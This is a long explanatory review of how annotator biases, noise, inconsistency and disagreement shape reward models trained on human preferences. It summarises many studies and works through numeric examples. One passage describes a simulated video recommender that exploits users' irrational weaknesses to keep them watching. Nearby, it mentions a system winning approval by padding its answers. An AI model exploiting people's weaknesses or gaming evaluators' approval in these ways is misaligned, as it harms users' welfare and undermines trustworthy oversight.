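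Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can even help reveal what people value. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions tested, so their driving revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this supplied about half of the information needed to identify the reward. Random noise can help for a similar reason. If an annotator always picks the better answer, we learn only which answer is better, but if they pick it 73% or 88% of the time, we can also work out how much better it is, provided that we know β.

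The benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than a guess made before seeing any behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to improve the inference. They used only simulated people because, they explain, scoring an inference about real people requires knowing what those people want, which experimenters can learn only by making assumptions about those people's biases.

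Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a reward inferred from people's behaviour can be badly wrong even when the model of that behaviour is almost perfect. In the worst case, when people choose from a continuous range of actions, the error in the reward can be more than half the largest possible error, however closely the model matches their true behaviour. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

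A further condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it over another. When this holds, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played.

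This is encouraging for anyone who already knows roughly what people want. The players were presumably trying to reach the pad, and Hong and colleagues assume the data would identify the true reward if the model of the person were right. Their guarantee also compares that model with the person at the true reward. A developer who doesn't know whether length is a bias can't make that comparison, because r with a bias and r* without one predict the labels equally well.

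### Systems that know people's weaknesses

If a developer does manage to learn people's biases, the knowledge can be misused. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and aims only to have the user watch it to the end. Each video has five features that people may value, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that someone watches the whole video is

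e^(−d² − k²),

where d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and k is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The value to the user is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else. A video with d² = 0.2 and k² = 0 therefore leaves the user 10 points worse off but has an 82% chance of holding them to the end. One with d² = 0.05 and k² = 0.7 is worth 5 points to them but has only a 47% chance.

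A service with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but the average value to users was about −2.4. When a service always chose the video users would most prefer, users finished only 46% of the videos, but the average value was about +3. Among the services that started with partial information, the one that had information only about preferences did the least harm. It became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses, while the service that started with information about weaknesses became less harmful as it learned users' preferences.

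Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Much of this result follows from how their simulation is set up, because only preferences contribute to the user's welfare and the service gives no weight to that welfare. A service that did give it weight used its knowledge of preferences to benefit users. The danger is still relevant to reward models, because an estimate of how much padding sways each annotator can help a developer subtract the effect or help a system win approval by padding its answers.

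They recommend that AI systems learn values directly from examples people have labelled as values, instead of first learning biases and then inferring values from behaviour. A developer could follow this advice by asking annotators whether a longer answer should count as better. But the annotators' replies would also be judgements, and might depend on the wording of the question.

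## When one evaluator gives conflicting judgements

With only one label from each annotator, a developer can't tell a lasting view from a passing one. Asking the same person the same question again helps. If the late-shift annotator still prefers the long armistice answer the next morning, tiredness probably wasn't the reason. If the annotator now prefers the short one, something about one of the two occasions affected the choice, but the change doesn't show which choice was a mistake, or whether either was.

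### Splitting a score into parts

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, study the same problem among doctors, judges and officials. Two judges may give different sentences for the same crime, and one judge may decide differently in the morning and the afternoon. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to cancer treatment, explains the book's terms. Bias is error in one direction on average, and noise is unwanted variation. Level noise is a constant difference between judges, as when one oncologist always outlines a larger area for radiation than another. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, such as a certain type of tumour. Occasion noise, which the book counts as part of pattern noise, comes from temporary causes such as fatigue or time pressure.

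People tend to underestimate noise. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply a similar model to the labels that train AI systems. In a simplified form, for ratings, it is

score = overall average + item + severity + stable reaction + occasion.

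The item part is how much better or worse people in general find this answer than the average answer. Severity is how generous or strict the annotator is with every answer. The stable reaction is how much more or less the annotator consistently likes this answer than the first two parts predict. The occasion part is whatever changes between the annotator's ratings of the same answer.

Suppose Anna and Ben each score the long and short answers about the armistice out of 100, once in the morning and once in the last hour of a shift:

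| | Long, morning | Long, last hour | Short, morning | Short, last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 79 | 87 | 61 | 53 |
| **Ben** | 51 | 43 | 49 | 57 |

The eight scores average 60. The long answer averages 65 and the short one 55, so the item part is 5 points up or down. Anna averages 70 and Ben 50, so severity is 10 points up or down. These two parts predict that Anna will give the long answer 60 + 5 + 10 = 75, but Anna's average for it is 83. The other 8 points are Anna's stable reaction to that answer. Anna's two scores for it are each 4 points away from 83, and this is the occasion part. The other scores work out the same way, with the same sizes but different signs. Squaring the sizes gives variances, which add up to the total of 205:

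| Part | Size | Variance | Share | Name in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 5 | 25 | 12% | Not noise |
| Severity | 10 | 100 | 49% | Level noise |
| Stable reaction | 8 | 64 | 31% | Pattern noise |
| Occasion | 4 | 16 | 8% | Occasion noise, within pattern noise |

An annotator's severity doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer. Anna's generosity, for example, raises both scores equally. Over the two occasions, Anna prefers the long answer by 26 points and Ben prefers the short one by 6. But in the morning Ben scored the long answer higher, 51 to 49, so a developer who collected labels only then would record that both annotators prefer the long answer.

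Scores from one occasion aren't enough to separate the stable reaction from the occasion part either. The combined variance of the two is 16 using only the morning scores, 144 using only the last hour's scores, and 80 using the full table. In practice even two occasions are too few, because an average of two scores still contains some of the passing variation.

Of the four parts, only the occasion part is plainly accidental. The item part can include an error that both annotators make, and if the long answer always appears first on the screen, it also includes the advantage of coming first. Ben's stable reaction may be a taste for short answers, or he may know when the Treaty of Versailles was signed while Anna may not. Asking them again wouldn't reveal which, because both tastes and gaps in knowledge can persist.

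The occasion part can also include good judgements, such as the bereaved annotator's choice of the clumsy condolence note. A developer who relied on repeated testing would class that choice as occasion noise, and averaging it away would discard what the annotator had learned from grief.

### Whether a stable reaction is an error

*Noise* is about judgements that ought to be identical, such as insurance premiums, which shouldn't depend on which underwriter sets them. That assumption fits matters of taste less well, so someone has to decide whether Ben's stable reaction counts as noise before calculating anything.

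Chew and colleagues treat an annotator's stable personal reaction to an item differently depending on whether the item has one correct label for everybody. If it does, the reaction is an error. If each annotator can have their own correct label, the reaction is part of what the label should express, and the annotator errs only by expressing it unreliably.

They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labelled whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged blind whether each label made sense with its explanation. Errors defined as departures from the consensus varied more with the item than with the annotator, while errors defined as labels the annotator later rejected varied a great deal with the annotator and hardly at all with the item. On ambiguous items, the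 odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher but the odds of rejecting one's own label were about a third lower, so people evidently stood by their own readings even where others disagreed.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one. The evidence is suggestive, but the study had only four annotators, and it measured ambiguity from their annotations, which inflates the ninefold figure. The conclusion also relies on some annotators accepting each other's labels more readily than their general strictness would predict. Four of the sixteen pairings paired an annotator with themselves, which may explain part of this. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree because they share a shortcut.

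Severity seems to matter less in some real data than in Anna and Ben's scores. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews for four research funders, found that disagreement came mostly from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. It also treats some of this disagreement as useful, because reviewers have different expertise.

### How often people reverse themselves

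*Decision System Engineering* estimates that occasion noise accounts for at least 20% of a person's error when they guess twice in a row, and at least 49% when the guesses are three weeks apart. The rest is personal bias, which repeating the question can't remove. People presumably remember their first guess when asked again immediately, so a quick retest makes them seem more consistent than they are.

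*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Ten people compared responses to their own past questions, then repeated 75 of them three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Not every change was a reversal, since they could also answer "about the same".

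If each choice were independent, a person who picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time. In the early work on language models, two different people agreed on about 73% of comparisons. This suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individual annotators being inconsistent, although the tasks differed, so the figures don't show that people agree with others more than with themselves. The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it leaves out mild preferences that people may really have.

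Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

The changes weren't just random slips. Everyone in the sample had passed the attention checks. People changed their answers more often when they weighed more factors, such as waiting time and number of dependent children, and when the patients were harder to choose between. Their answers were also somewhat less stable when they took longer to decide. We would expect the opposite if haste caused most of the changes, although a distracted person may also be slow.

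About half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and simplified the task, in which case the developer should trust the early sessions. Or they may have worked out what they cared about most, in which case the developer should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices can't show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over time, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

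Asking for reasons has its own problem, because people may defend a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times for each person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

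Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering, but it could also mean that they forgot what they read or trusted the website. Some explanations fitted the response the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. It is more certain that asking annotators to justify a label they are shown is a poor test of whether they hold that view, so a retest should hide the first answer.

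Conflicts on close comparisons may matter most for training. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

### Answers without opinions

Some people may change their answers because they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, after studying surveys in which the same people answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between their answers was so low that many seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Surveys that offer "I don't know" get very different results.

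Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators also produce non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's preferences. They analysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

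Both figures include differences that aren't conflicts. In PRISM, the chatbot's reply was identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, so in the other 71 the annotator may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests. In four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request worse than the other and thought a careful person should rate it higher. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator did rate the worse request higher, by more than 15 points.

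The stricter count for PluriHarms is more informative. In 47 cases, an annotator gave scores more than 30 points apart to two requests that meant the same thing. In another 31, an annotator rated the milder request more than 15 points higher. These 78 cases are 12% of the 673. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The annotators as a group rated the first request about 15 points higher than the second, so its wording may have alarmed many of them, or the two requests may not have been quite equivalent.

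For a closer look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four classes and proposed a treatment for each:

| Class | Cases | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
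| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

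The second class follows Slovic's view of preferences. Someone scoring the reply about Kanye West could reasonably see it as balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore think such answers carry some information about what the annotator cares about, whereas a non-attitude carries none. The distinction is useful because a statistical model could otherwise treat both as the same kind of noise.

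### From inconsistency to error

The 57% is a share of the 44 conflicts, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The person who rated the greeting gave three scores, which make three pairs, and so may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the conflicts by judgement, looking at each exchange and asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 conflicts over generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 over subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks. They consider this evidence that the classes are meaningful, but we would expect a strong association anyway because they had used the content to assign the classes. They acknowledge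 that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

Even the greeting's scores might have an explanation other than indifference. The annotator might have enjoyed the greeting the first time and found it tedious the third. Or, if other replies were on the screen, a 50 might have meant that this one was no better than the rest. These explanations are less likely, but the scores don't rule them out.

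Consistent judgements can also mislead. An annotator who wrongly believes that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1918 may give the long answer full marks every time. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for a valid label, since an annotator may also consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in an unusual way.

Consistency is probably not necessary. Suppose an annotator cares a lot about both kindness and accuracy. On Monday they think of the frightened student and score the long answer 80. On Thursday they think of the wrong date and score it 40. On reflection, they would stand by both scores. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. In the standard choice model with β = 1, that preference corresponds to a gap of 1.1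 points between the two answers. Excluding the annotator for inconsistency would remove their view that both kindness and accuracy matter.

A developer can test whether an annotator is torn or has no view by asking for separate scores. The torn annotator might give the long answer 90 for kindness and 30 for accuracy on both days, and only the overall score would change. If the separate scores change as well, the annotator more likely has no view or isn't reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate ratings for answers with both strengths and weaknesses, though they didn't test whether this makes people more consistent.

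### Checks for conflicting answers

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two main checks. A test-retest check, which is meant to find non-attitudes, repeats an item later without telling the annotator. A framing check, which is meant to find constructed preferences, rewords an item without changing its meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" wouldn't work as a framing check, because they are different questions and an annotator can answer them differently without conflict.

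The cheapest version repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to notice someone who answers at random but not to rank the others. With 20 repeats, someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%. Combining the repeats from many annotators shows more reliably which questions people answer inconsistently, and the developer can then rewrite those questions without excluding anybody.

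### What filtering does to the values learned

Excluding inconsistent annotators can change which values a reward model learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would therefore probably learn a stricter standard of harm.

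They see the difference as a sign that inconsistent ratings are biased towards permissiveness. But PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so they measured consistency indirectly, by comparing each person's ratings of different requests on the same theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that a person's ratings have little structure, but it can also occur when someone is distinguishing between harmless and serious requests. Suppose two people rate five requests about privacy that range from harmless to serious. One gives 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 800, so if the expected variance is 1,000 for both people, their ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. By this measure the second person is far less consistent,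 but they might give exactly the same scores next week. They are also more permissive on average, so the measure itself could produce some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

The flipped verdicts also need careful interpretation. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Many verdicts evidently depend on which five annotators are drawn, whichever half a developer keeps.

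Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and the other traits they examined explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group. But it does remove a disproportionate number of permissive ratings, which a developer who describes it only as quality control may not notice. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Testing that would require choosing ratings to compare the model with, and the filtered and unfiltered annotators disagree about how harmful the requests are.

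## When evaluators disagree with one another

Two annotators can each answer a question consistently and still disagree with each other. Repeating the question or counting votes won't explain why. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, argues that majority labels present value-laden judgements as facts. But it acknowledges that when three annotators split 2–1, one of them may simply have misread the post.

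### Four causes of disagreement

Some disagreements come from slips. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, the first sentence says little effort went into converting people in Asia to Christianity, despite the presence of the Jesuits. The second says the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators marked a contradiction, but one also marked the second sentence as following from the first, with an explanation that fits neither sentence. That annotator later rejected the second label. A developer should correct or discard labels like this.

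Other disagreements come from ambiguous tasks. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One response describes how robust the server is, and the other displays a command prompt and waits. Which is better depends on what the user wanted, so the developer should clarify the instruction or train the assistant to ask.

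Annotators can also understand the task but read the criterion differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose two annotators compare the answers about the armistice, and both know that the long one gets the treaty's date wrong. One picks the short answer as more informative, and the other picks the long answer as more supportive. Both would pick the short answer if the developer asked which is more informative, and the long one if the developer asked which is more supportive.

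Each annotator correctly answered the question as they understood it. They may agree about how much information and support each matter to a frightened student, so their labels don't show a difference in values. The developer should define the criterion or ask for two ratings. Discarding one annotator's label would throw away a correct answer, and training a separate reward model for each annotator would treat a difference in vocabulary as a difference in what they want.

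Retesting doesn't reveal this problem, because each annotator reads the word the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criterion, or looking for questions that divide groups who otherwise judge alike. But developers sometimes leave criteria vague on purpose. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) explains that many want the reward model to learn which factors matter from annotators' judgements, especially those of experts. A precise definition removes the confusion, but it also decides in advance some of what the annotators' judgements were meant to show.

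Finally, annotators may have different values. Zhang and colleagues found a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other states that physical discipline is not acceptable. Two people who agree about what hitting does to an animal may still disagree about whether it is wrong. In that case the developer should keep both judgements and decide openly which to follow, or whether to follow different ones for different users. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) instead lists better instructions or a revised labelling scheme as remedies for subjectivity, just as it does for ambiguity. These remedies produce consistent labels, but on a question like this one the labels would express the values of whoever wrote the instructions.

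### From noise to an end in itself

For decades, researchers who collected labels assumed that each item had one correct label. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes methods, dating back to 1979, that estimate each annotator's competence by treating consensus as correct and disagreement as error. Some researchers were studying patterns of disagreement by 2008, but *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) reports that this early work mostly used those patterns to steer models away from hard cases.

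Collecting more labels did not remove the disagreement. When one project collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, most items still had more than one common answer. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys the methods that followed, which increasingly model disagreement instead of removing it.

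Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that preserving disagreement between evaluators is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Developers collect preference data to learn which outputs people consider better, and people weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. These differences reflect plural human values, so reducing them to one label implies a consensus that doesn't exist. Chatbots now influence what many people decide and believe. Xu and colleagues conclude that pluralism should guide how developers design these systems, whether or not it improves performance.

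The claim matters most when preserving disagreement is expensive. Someone who values disagreement only as information will stop paying to preserve it once it no longer improves the model. Xu and colleagues accept the extra cost and want developers to recruit a wider range of annotators and publish each person's labels. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do.

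One problem is that Xu and colleagues count ambiguity among the sources of variation that "cannot and should not be eliminated". If the user had written a clearer prompt about the PostgreSQL server, the disagreement would have disappeared and nobody's values would have been lost. This suggests that developers should protect people's values rather than variation itself, which matters because it is evidence of those values. Xu and colleagues could restrict their claim to differences in values, but developers would then have to identify those differences.

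Separating variation from error is difficult to do from the labels alone. Gruber and colleagues point out the circularity of inferring from disagreement that a task is subjective, then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. *NUTMEG* adds that methods that learn from all disagreement also learn from mistakes and deliberate sabotage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation remains a practical challenge.

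### How much of the disagreement is error

Xu and colleagues argue that most disagreement is legitimate, citing Zhang and colleagues' study of two datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or none. They found that 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 31% overall. Xu and colleagues say that fewer than 25% of these cases are due to pure annotation error.

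That figure doesn't measure annotators' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The errors in the last row are in the chatbots' responses, such as false statements that annotators may overlook or weigh differently. The full list has no category for an annotator's own slip, such as clicking the wrong button. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160% when the remaining causes are included. A pair that differs in length could therefore also involve a slip. Still, the study shows that most diverging pairs contain a visible difference about which sensible people could disagree.

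Some disagreement may arise only because annotators have to pick a winner. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Annotators who would accept both dates may still choose different ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with three responses per prompt and three people judging each. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

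This does not strongly support the claim that several answers are often valid, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence, because some of the responses that a single-winner rule would discard had coherent local or practical justifications.

### Asking annotators to check themselves

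Weber-Genzel and colleagues devised a way to measure annotators' mistakes. It uses the second round of the data that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, in which annotators judged all the explanations blind, including their own. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. If at least one of them does, it does not count as an error, even if everyone else rejects it.

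By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Removing the explanations that their authors no longer accepted raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the variation remained, with the average number of labels per sentence pair falling from 1.76 to 1.50. Earlier annotators had already disagreed about these sentence pairs, so 15% isn't an estimate for ordinary data.

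Annotators' checks of their own labels matter because they can catch mistakes that other annotators miss. In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked a contradiction but later rejected that label, while two of the other three accepted it. The annotator was right to reject it, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Weber-Genzel and colleagues would have kept this mistake if they had kept every label that most of the other annotators accepted.

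The method resembles a modest form of idealised judgement, in which the same person judges again after more time and reading other people's reasons. But annotators may still repeat a mistake they haven't noticed, or give up a sound view because the other explanations sound more confident.

Annotators can also stand by individual labels without having a consistent way of judging. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested for one by training a program to guess which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation, after removing as much as they could of the content that came from the sentences being labelled. On new sentence pairs, the program guessed correctly 57% of the time from one annotation (chance was 25%) and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. A second dataset, about paraphrases, showed the same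 pattern.

This is good evidence that individuals differ in lasting ways, although each dataset had only four annotators. It is weaker evidence of lasting values, because the differences include writing habits, such as explanation length and how often annotators quote the text. A habitual mistake would also make someone easy to recognise. The experiment shows why a developer who wants to find characteristic deviations needs many labels from each person and a record of who gave them.

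### What averaging does to a divided group

Most reward models have no such record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't see. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. One possible answer covers the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, and another covers something else. Suppose the two answers are worth this much to each group:

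| | Low-income students (20%) | High-income students (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer about the grant** | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| **Other answer** | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

The answer about the grant is better on average, because it helps a few students a great deal and is only slightly worse for the others. But if each student chooses the answer that is better for them, the other answer wins 80% of comparisons. A standard reward model will therefore score it 1.39 points higher. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, then after training with λ = 1/3 it will give the answer about the grant only 1.5% of the time.

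Now suppose that answer is worth only 2 to low-income students. Its average falls to 3.6, so the other answer is better overall, but the students make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

With more than two answers, the majority doesn't always win either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare every pair equally often, the standard model ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose annotators compare a short answer about the armistice, a warm answer with the right dates and a warm answer with a wrong date:

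- 60% prefer the short answer, then the warm correct one, then the warm wrong one;
- 40% prefer the warm correct answer, then the warm wrong one, then the short one.

The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The warm correct answer beats the short answer 40% of the time and the wrong answer every time, an average of 70%, so it ranks first even though most annotators prefer the short answer. This ranking may be a good compromise, but it gives the majority a reason to lie. If they pretended to prefer the wrong answer to the warm correct one, the warm correct answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would rank first.

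Maximising average value could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. It may also require information that developers lack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the best single policy for people with different preferences can require knowing which annotator, or type of annotator, gave each label.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

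If a reward model gives two answers the same score, people may be indifferent between them, or half may love one and half the other. To distinguish these cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models to predict the probability of each possible score for an answer. They call this distributional preference learning.

They tested it on a dataset in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The models weren't given the criterion behind each label. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One distributional model did so 32% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The distributional model judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard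 model.

The cautious rule works because a harmful answer can score well for helpfulness and terribly for harmlessness, which gives it a wide range. In the college example, the rule would also favour the answer about the grant, whose lowest value is 4, over the one whose lowest value is 0. But the rule gives a near-veto to any group that strongly dislikes an answer. We also can't tell from a wide range alone what caused it. In this experiment the cause was a mixture of criteria, but different values or frequent slips could produce the same range.

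Later work on real disagreements has had more modest success. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen divisive pair of responses as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. On MultiPref, a standard model did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and their distributional model did so 62% of the time. The two models were equally good at predicting which response an annotator would prefer.

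*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. If a reward model predicts an average score and a spread for each answer, multiplying all of these by the same number doesn't change the choices it predicts. For example, if two answers' averages are one point apart and each has a spread of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people choose the one with the higher average. It predicts the same if the averages are three points apart and each answer has a spread of 3.

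Their solution is to add two labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2 points. If 84% of people say an answer clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high bar, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 1 but the spread is about 4, so people are much more divided. Fang and colleagues mostly lacked human labels of this kind and derived them from other reward models and AI judges, whose built-in assumptions may have influenced the result.

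An average and a spread still can't distinguish two opposed camps from a wide range of opinions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each rating on a scale, so a divided group can appear as two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model's predictions have several peaks more often when human ratings are more divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models to match the annotators' split, so that if 80% of people prefer one answer to another, about 80% of the models score it higher.

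Preserving disagreement can make a model perform worse where annotators agree. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers label each for sexism. Models that learned the proportion of annotators who called a comment sexist matched human judgments better on contested comments than models trained on majority labels, but worse on unanimous ones. Neither these models nor ones that predicted each annotator's label separately could reliably identify which comments were contested.

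### When a shared view rests on a false belief

Suppose 30% of annotators learned from a school textbook that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1918 instead of 1919. Whenever a developer asks them, they prefer the long answer about the armistice. A month later they still accept their own explanations and approve of one another's. A distributional reward model would show two groups of annotators. *NUTMEG*, which estimates a separate correct label for each group, would presumably count the long answer as correct for the 30%.

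But these annotators may have the same values as everyone else. They want the student to get the right date, and would probably change their labels if they saw the treaty. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) observes that differences in background knowledge can lead people to different but reasonable judgements. These annotators reason well from what they were taught, but that is no reason for the reward model to learn the wrong date.

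Ordinary readers can also agree with one another and all miss the same thing. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), people without training judged chatbots' replies to users seeking emotional support. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the replies that two trained annotators agreed had endorsed the user's view or conduct. Recognising endorsement takes some judgement, so the trained annotators may not always have been right, but a majority vote of untrained readers is evidently a poor way to detect it.

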